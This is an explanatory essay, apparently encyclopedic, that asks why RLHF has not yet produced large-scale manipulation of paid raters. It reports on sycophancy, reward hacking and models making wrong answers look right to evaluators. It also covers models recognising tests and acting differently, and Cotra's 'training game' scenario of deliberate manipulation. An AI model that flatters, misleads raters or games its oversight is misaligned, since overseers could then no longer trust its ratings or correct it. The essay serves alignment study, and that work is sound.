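# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback has not yet produced large-scale manipulation of raters

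## What was predicted, and what would count as manipulating a rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments. Raters, usually paid workers who follow written guidelines, mark which of the model's outputs they prefer, and training then shifts the model toward outputs like those. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the central method for finishing large language models before release, and lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard among the models trained this way.

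Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, saw early that a model rewarded for pleasing raters could do so by fooling them instead of doing good work. Several argued that sufficiently capable models would fool them. Chat models have since flattered people, and in experiments some have led human checkers to accept wrong answers. But nobody has publicly documented a model that deliberately manipulated its paid raters on a large scale. Whether this is surprising depends on what the researchers predicted and what counts as manipulation.

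### How the training works

Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward, such as the score in a game. They replaced that reward with the judgments of a person who watches two short clips of behavior and says which is better.

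1. Raters compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns the raters' choices. This is a separate model that takes in an answer and returns a score. Developers adjust it until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the answers they passed over.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model. The policy is the chat model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

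In the notation of Casper and colleagues, the third step looks for new parameters θ_new that maximize the average of

r(x) + λ(θ, θ_new, x)

over the outputs x that the new policy writes. Here r(x) is the reward model's score, θ stands for the parameters of the starting model, and λ is a term that restrains the training. That term is commonly a KL penalty, a charge on the reward that grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

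The policy is trained against a reward model, which approximates raters' judgments, which in turn approximate what the developers want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three rewards: the true quality of an answer, the rating that a person with limited time gives it, and the score that the reward model computes. An answer can exploit a flaw found only in the reward model, in which case a person who reads it will see that it is bad. It is a candidate for manipulating a rater only if it exploits a flaw that the reward model learned from people, because then the person will approve it too.

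### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of one evaluator's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

The same announcement contains the best-known early case of a system that fooled its evaluators. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The robot moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators took this for success, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could judge depth.

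The hand had no language, and nothing in its task would have taught it what a person is. The evaluators saw a flat picture that left out depth, so movements that exploited the omission earned reward, which required no knowledge that anyone was watching. Lang, Foote and colleagues later formalized this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and proved that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters see only part of what happens.

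### The argument, premise by premise

The prediction about manipulation takes the robot hand's situation and adds a system that does understand its audience. It rests on four premises.

Raters make systematic errors, and the reward model learns these as though they were preferences, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. Casper and colleagues expect systematic errors because raters paid per example have a motive to hurry and because common misconceptions lead many raters to the same mistake. More time does not always help: Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit.

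Some of these errors can be exploited for reward. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. But a lie has to go undetected to pay. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, works through an example in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023). Suppose that raters score answers from 1 to 7, that a good honest answer gets 6, a successful deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. With a probability p of escaping detection, deception pays on average only if

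6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which means that p must exceed about 91 percent. Steinhardt concludes that blatant deception might stay absent while models improve and then appear rather suddenly.

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) stresses that punishing the deceptions raters catch helps, but also leaves uncaught deception as the strategy that earns more reward. Cotra goes further, arguing that honesty can at best earn as much as gaming the ratings, and only if the training data contain no case in which the model could see that dishonesty would earn more. She was not persuaded by some people's suggestion that training would settle on honesty, even at somewhat lower reward, because it is a simpler or more natural strategy. She objected that this relies on training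 being too weak in exactly the way that would suit its designers.

A model that understands people will find the exploits. The robot hand could find its trick by trial and error because a gripper can move to only so many places. A persuasive false argument is much harder to find by chance, but knowledge of the reader narrows the search. It also helps if the model has situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and how people judge its outputs. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that behaves as intended most of the time and exploits errors only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice.

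The premises about error, reward and reinforcement have decent support, and the robot hand shows that they can all hold at once. They imply that exploitable errors create pressure to exploit them, but leave open how strong that pressure is and whether a given model ever tries the behavior that would earn the reward. Most of the disagreement is about those two questions and about how much a model must understand before its knowledge of people makes a difference.

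### What the predictions covered

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made an early version of the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," because a system that can predict people's mistakes needs little change to exploit them. They also worried that human modelling would make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and inspectors approve the plan. Their approval is fair evidence that the plan is good if the system knows nothing about what people approve of. But if it has learned from human approval, the plan may suit the inspectors better than the passengers. The essay is about designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better. It gives no dates, and Kumar and Garrabrant said they did not intend the arguments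 to be decisive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky states the premise about raters most sharply in his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AGI, hosted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings is one that has also learned their errors. A system could then earn a high reward by deceiving its operators. But he also says that many alignment problems will not appear in weaker systems, and he places deliberate deception of programmers at the level of superintelligence. On his account, a well-behaved chat model is therefore not evidence for or against his prediction.

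Cotra gave the fullest story. In it, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks until it can do the work of a research scientist. Alex learns to appear safe at all times while manipulating its evaluators when that increases its reward, which she calls "playing the training game". Much of this manipulation would be mild, such as seeming more hardworking or kinder than it is, or leaning toward the evaluators' politics. She compared it to what employees and advertisers do every day, and thought the danger was what the same strategy would lead to once Alex had real power. The story explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks scales up to such models, and that safety efforts stay basic. She adopted the assumptions about racing and safety to start a discussion, without claiming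 they were true. She also thought the models of 2022 were too limited to play the training game.

Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, was more reserved in 2023. He expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble because it is hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions. But he wrote that almost all the arguments apply only after models pass human level, and that it was unclear how far after. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments could make this plausible, but could not raise its probability to 90 percent rather than 50.

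None of these four statements is a forecast that the chat models of 2022 to 2026 would manipulate their raters. Steinhardt came closest. Writing about language models trained with RLHF, he put the probability above 50 percent that emergent deception and emergent planning would both lead to reward hacking, meaning high reward gained in ways the designers did not intend. He expected more rating data and longer conversations to push in that direction. But he wrote only of "future models" and gave no date, and much reward hacking deceives no one. The absence of large-scale manipulation is therefore weak evidence against the four statements, and stronger evidence against the simpler claim that optimizing for approval produces manipulation in any model able to write fluently.

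### Where manipulation begins

Definitions of manipulation differ even for human beings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort them by four criteria.

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the system's reward during training. This is a fact about the training setup, and a system may never act on it, for instance because it has had too little data or training.
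- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective. The criterion separates a systematic pattern from an accident. There is no agreed way to measure it.
- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behavior. Influence that a person knows about and agrees to is persuasion.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is often a matter of values, as with organ-donor forms that enroll people unless they opt out.

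Harm to raters is easier to judge than harm to most people because raters have a defined task, which is to pick the better answer. An influence that gets them to pick the worse one defeats that purpose. A model manipulates raters when it raises its ratings by exploiting their errors or weaknesses in ways they would reject if they understood them. The manipulation is deliberate when the model represents this exploitation as its means of getting higher ratings.

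What counts as manipulating a rater depends heavily on whether the definition requires intent. Steinhardt defined deception without requiring it, as fooling the supervisor instead of doing the task because that earns at least as much reward. By that standard he already had examples in early 2023, such as a model that opened its replies with "There is no single right answer to this question" when there was one. Showing intent would take evidence about how the model arrived at its answer, which the answer alone rarely provides.

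The behavior that people have in mind when they discuss the prediction runs along a scale of four steps.

1. Pleasing style. The model learns surface features that raters like. Wen and colleagues cite a model, studied by Singhal and colleagues, that trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer network StackExchange and ended up writing longer answers of lower quality.
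2. Sycophancy. The model tells people what they want to hear, for example by matching its answer to the views a supervisor has stated, whether or not they are true.
3. Misleading a rater about correctness. The model gets better at making wrong answers look right. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages, its accuracy barely changed, but the share of its wrong answers that human evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one setup.
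4. Deliberate manipulation fitted to a particular rater. For paid raters the example has to be hypothetical. Steinhardt notes that in a short exchange a model can only use tricks that work on the average person. In a longer one it could infer a rater's politics, background or fears from what the rater writes, and choose its arguments to suit.

The missing manipulation is the tailored, deliberate kind at step four, and any knowing, large-scale use of step three against the paid raters who train commercial models. Pleasing style, sycophancy and misleading answers have all been observed. For misleading answers, the experiment by Wen and colleagues measured the effect on evaluators but did not establish that the model planned it. An explanation for the gap has to be consistent with all of these findings. The robot hand is already evidence against any explanation that implies RLHF gives models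 no incentive at all to exploit raters' errors.

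## What trained models have been seen to do to their raters

Sycophancy is the best measured behavior on the scale. Most tests look for it toward users. A researcher writes a prompt in which the user states an opinion, then checks whether the model's answer shifts toward that opinion. The results are relevant to raters because models may have learned the habit from ratings.

### Sycophancy in the early chat assistants

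Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants whose developers had used human feedback: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMA 2. All five showed sycophancy on four tasks. Newer models have since replaced them, but the study is still useful because it traced the behavior back to the reward model and the ratings, which a test of a finished assistant cannot do.

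- Feedback: the assistant commented on a math solution, an argument or a poem. Its comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- Challenges: after a correct answer, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
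- Stated beliefs: the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. This cut accuracy by up to 27 percent, in LLaMA 2. GPT-4 held up best.
- Copied errors: the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants frequently went along with this, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

To see whether raters had encouraged any of this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which one agreed more with the user. The researchers then fitted a model in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

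σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature affects raters' choices, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This simple model predicted 71.3 percent of the choices it was not trained on, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though not the best in every variant of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that a rater chose an answer by more than about six percentage points, so the ratings rewarded agreement only slightly.

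Even a slight bias could grow if training optimizes hard for it, so the researchers tested stronger optimization in two ways. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimization. As N rose to 32 with Claude 2's reward model, biased feedback increased, but deference to stated beliefs and copied errors decreased. The second was the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, during which biased feedback and copied errors both increased. Because the two methods changed copied errors in opposite directions and started from different models, it is hard to say whether optimizing against this reward model raises sycophancy in general.

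In another comparison, Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Best-of-N sampling then picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. The reward model could evidently distinguish the more truthful answers to some extent, but without the request it sometimes favored answers that agreed with the user.

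In the part of the study closest to manipulating raters, the researchers prompted a model to agree convincingly with each of 266 common misconceptions, and had a reward model pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers then compared these answers with truthful ones, judging answers to someone else's misconception without being able to look anything up. They usually preferred a truthful answer that included an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Claude 2's reward model scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a truthful explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time. Persuasive falsehoods could therefore have earned reward on hard questions. The study doesn't show that training would have taught a model to write them, because,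 as Wen and colleagues point out, the falsehoods came from a prompt that explicitly told the model to deceive.

### Where the sycophancy came from

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that the sycophancy probably came partly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but that the sycophancy remained.

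Commentators disagree about how much ratings contribute to sycophancy. Those who doubt that ratings are the main cause cite Perez and colleagues, who tested Anthropic models in 2022 and found about as much sycophancy before any RLHF as after a thousand steps of it. They suggested that a model could learn to agree from online discussions between like-minded people. In 2023 Wei and colleagues at Google also found sycophancy in large pretrained models, and more after supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. By contrast, a rerun of Perez's test on older OpenAI models found no sycophancy in those that had only been pretrained. Among the fine-tuned models, though, sycophancy did not depend on whether OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which suggests that the supervised data made the difference.

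Those who do blame ratings reply that the training method matters less than what it aims at. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that people liked also optimizes for their approval, though more weakly, so raters' tastes can get into a model without reinforcement learning. They can also get in through pretraining. Text collected after about late 2023 contains many ChatGPT conversations, so if RLHF had made ChatGPT sycophantic, later models could learn sycophancy by imitation. Researchers would then find it in those models before their own RLHF had started. This objection probably doesn't apply to Claude 2, because its training data end in early 2023. The same commentators also cite the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after it made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic.

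Others accept that RLHF may increase sycophancy but do not think this reveals much about raters' weaknesses. An ordinary rater can recognize when an assistant apologizes for a correct answer. If developers warned raters about such behavior and trained on prompts that tend to bring it out, most of it might disappear. Errors that raters miss even after a warning are a harder problem. If this is right, the experiment with misconceptions is better evidence about the prediction than the experiment with poems.

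The best explanation of these findings is that pretraining and supervised data can produce a lot of sycophancy on their own, and raters' mild preference for agreement helps preserve it and sometimes adds to it. Sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that RLHF teaches models new ways to exploit raters, because much of it was present before RLHF began. It is better evidence that raters' biases end up in reward models, which Sharma and colleagues observed directly in the reward model for Claude 2.

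### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models than the ones in that study are also sycophantic. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested whether seven widely used assistants would change their answers to 600 multiple-choice questions in response to expressions of doubt, appeals to authority or wrong suggestions. It also tested whether they accepted correct suggestions, since a model that never changed its answer would resist all pressure but also reject valid corrections. The assistants differed substantially on both measures. Some changed their answers readily but were not good at telling right corrections from wrong ones.

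Anthropic studied conversations with actual users and reported sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog in May 2026). Both subjects, which the company described as exceptions, lack an answer key that a rater could check responses against.

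These numbers do not show a trend, because the tests measure different things. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on another that measures flattery in social situations. The newer tests show that several more years of training have not removed sycophancy, and that its level varies a lot between assistants. They provide little evidence about effects on raters, because they record what a model tells a user and not how that answer would have changed a rating.

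### Wrong answers that look right

The experiment by Wen and colleagues measured how a trained model affected the people checking its work. It used two tasks with known answers, so the researchers could tell when an evaluator was wrong.

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

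For the QuALITY passages, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the passages, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people tend to check a program by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded each program for passing the two simplest of its tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

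They then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers about passages, and ten students to judge the programs. The Upwork group had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody was told whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

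| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

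Accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column gives the false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. That rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setup and 18.3 points on programs.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and they spent 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, against 540 before RLHF, so lazier checking does not explain the rise in their errors. The rise was widespread, with between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, making more errors after RLHF. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

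The evaluators' comments suggest that before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators that something was wrong. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

On programming tasks, RLHF made the models' code harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which incorrect programs tended to pass. In one example, the program from the RLHF-trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set, compared with 58.3 percent for the program from the model without RLHF. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a reward for passing simple tests favors code that passes them, even if it fails on everything else.

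### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). They had wanted to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code on the passages, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions. Even the starting model supplied with the code chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

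Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to truncated stories. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy, although LLaMA 2 could take 4,096. Using GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could only guess on most questions.

The reward models had even less information. They were given the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument but, unlike the human evaluators, not the story. They could not check an answer against the story, so they could only score how good the argument sounded. Because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the writing.

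Chandna and colleagues then reran the setup that combined the passages with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a model with a longer context, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's prompt. In this run, training raised both the reward and accuracy, which went from 49 to 72 percent. In the original run, accuracy had stayed near 50 percent.

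The rerun has limits, some of which its authors point out. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still have accepted more of the wrong answers. They also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they went back to the cut stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy fell back to about chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

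This second run weakens Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking, because the hacking did not recur when they removed the text again. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the new prompts must have mattered too, but they did not test which. A model that guesses at chance level could also still be getting better at defending its guesses, and only a new human study could rule that out.

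The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on this task, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward came from running tests, so it did not depend on a reward model that lacked the relevant text. But the original researchers chose that reward to imitate hurried evaluators, so the result shows what can happen when supervision is that shallow and is weaker evidence of how shallow a company's supervision actually is.

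Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had withheld the story to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long text. They said that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that the leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts but many others cannot. They also stressed that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They still described the behavior as unintended, but granted that intention comes in degrees.

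The reply is fair on the last point, since a flawed reward is not the same as an instruction to deceive. Its defense of the word "standard" is weaker. As Chandna and colleagues note, the original paper does not mention the cut stories, and a developer who discovered that a model was answering questions about text it had never seen would want to fix it. The original paper still offers evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when supervision is poor enough, and the programming task is the better example. It remains unclear how often this happens in a well-run pipeline. Chandna and colleagues do not doubt the incentive, and they accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behavior in released products.

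### Whether anyone would notice

Ratings cannot reveal successful manipulation, because it raises them just as better work does. Let q be the share of a model's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is then

qt + (1 − q)f.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that raters approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60 percent. It would rise to 70 percent if the model improved until three quarters of its answers were correct, or if its accuracy stayed the same but it got raters to approve 60 percent of its wrong answers. A company that looked only at approval would see the same progress in both cases.

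Developers read samples of their models' output, and Wen and colleagues agree that this catches most kinds of reward hacking. But an argument convincing enough to mislead raters may also mislead developers.

Developers also can't count on detecting the problem inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this approach had detected wrong programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on a secret cue, scoring 99.3 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that these models did not represent their errors as errors, in which case there was no sign of deception to find, though such models can still mislead raters.

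A more dependable check is to compare the raters' verdicts with known answers or with the judgment of experts who have plenty of time. If RLHF is teaching a model to mislead raters, the raters should approve more of its wrong answers after training than before. Expert judgment is too expensive to use for all of training, but the check needs only a sample. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task and about 150 hours of people's time.

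The misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues was a partial check of this kind on a commercial system. But the falsehoods were written on request, and the researchers called the dataset a proof of concept. The experiment shows where raters were vulnerable in 2023, but not that Claude 2 had learned to exploit that vulnerability. Benchmarks of finished assistants have a different gap. *SycoBench-600*, for example, also uses questions with known answers, but it does not record whether raters would have approved the wrong answers.

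A full test would compare raters' verdicts on a production model's answers, from before and after RLHF, with more reliable verdicts on the same answers. Companies hold most of this data, and outsiders usually lack it. A company might also run the comparison and never publish it.

The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against manipulation if someone would probably have found and reported a case. Let d be the probability of such a report if manipulation were happening. If false reports are rare, the absence of a report multiplies the odds that manipulation is happening by 1 − d. The odds fall to a tenth of what they were if d is 0.9, but only to four fifths if d is 0.2.

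The right value of d depends on the behavior. It is high for crude or frequent manipulation, such as openly appealing to raters for higher scores, because developers and users would see it in the transcripts. It is also fairly high for misleading answers in mathematics and programming, where known answers and thorough tests would reveal that a model's ratings had improved but its accuracy had not. It is much lower for long reports, personal advice and research summaries, where careful checking is slow and experts may disagree. Raters are also easiest to mislead on these tasks, so the public record provides the least evidence about manipulation where the prediction makes it most likely.

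## The view that models have been too weak to manipulate

A model that cannot manipulate its raters will behave well toward them, regardless of what it would do if it were more capable. Cotra made this argument in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the "creativity and situational awareness" to play the training game, so experiments on them provided little evidence about stronger models.

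Cotra asks the reader to imagine aliens, less technologically advanced than people, who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years and want to know whether the humans will conquer them. They could experiment on mice that an earlier ship left behind, but they would learn little about humans even from good experiments. Cotra thinks they would do better to reason from what they already believe. She called the analogy deliberately over-extreme and had more hope for experiments on small models, which have a more human range of abilities than mice do, including the ability to talk.

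The argument fits the behavior researchers have observed, such as long answers, code written to pass simple tests, and flattery. The first two require no knowledge of the person judging them, and flattery, as Cotra notes, works on almost everyone. Deception tailored to a particular rater takes much more ability.

Cotra also described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red objects, and design training that rewards using it. They would then correctly predict, many times and in different domains, that the model will instead show a specific different behavior, such as approaching purple objects. The good behavior of a chat model in 2022 could not count as such evidence, because nobody had shown that the model was able to manipulate.

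Her argument therefore depends on what models can do at a given date. Deliberate manipulation of a rater takes at least four abilities:

- knowing that someone is rating the answer
- predicting the errors this rater will make
- producing a persuasive false answer
- judging when the falsehood will go unnoticed

### Knowing that someone is rating the answer

The most detailed measurements are of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt.

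This stage of training contained no alignment tasks, yet on alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning identified the task as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, such as speculation about hidden tests, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

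A critique on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes this reading of the transcripts. It challenges the published examples, including one from a dataset of questions about a model's own situation. The objection to that example is fair, since a model can hardly answer a question about oversight without thinking about oversight. But it does not explain the rise on coding tasks, which don't ask about oversight.

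Newer models also recognize tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behavior was modest. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. About 6.5 percent of turns showed such signs without mentioning a test, and 1.1 percent mentioned one.

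Models' statements about being tested are therefore an incomplete measure of whether they recognize tests. Such statements have not become steadily more common, either. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the evaluation organization Apollo Research found them in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Still, recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and that adding awareness reduced it.

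These findings concern tests and automated graders. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 percent of assistant turns. Models of 2025 and 2026 can often detect when they are being scored, but nobody has shown how often they recognize that a paid human rater will read a particular chat answer.

### Predicting the rater's errors

A model could exploit errors that most raters share or the errors of one particular rater. There is better evidence that models can predict people in general than that they can predict a particular person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then had open models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent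 the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive.

Information about individuals helped much less. The same researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions age, ideology and other personal details. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

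Models also make mistakes about what graders want. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying every instruction. Predicting one rater's mistakes from a short prompt is probably the weakest of the four abilities. But a model could manipulate raters on a large scale by relying on errors that most of them make.

### Producing a persuasive false answer

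In the 2025 persuasion study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models. The model was prompted to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models trained with ten times as much computation shifted ratings by about 1.6 points more. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is too weak to persuade.

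A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with people who had good reason to be persuasive, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information. The best human persuaders in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

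| Human persuaders | Experience | Opinion change they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd-workers | No selection | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected crowd-workers | Top tenth or so of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations over a career | 6.9 | 5.9 |

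The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Without that limit, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

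The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the effects on opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading matters little for ratings, because a rater gives a verdict within minutes.

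The AI's advantage came largely from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when it had to write at human speed. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information in the 2025 study, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

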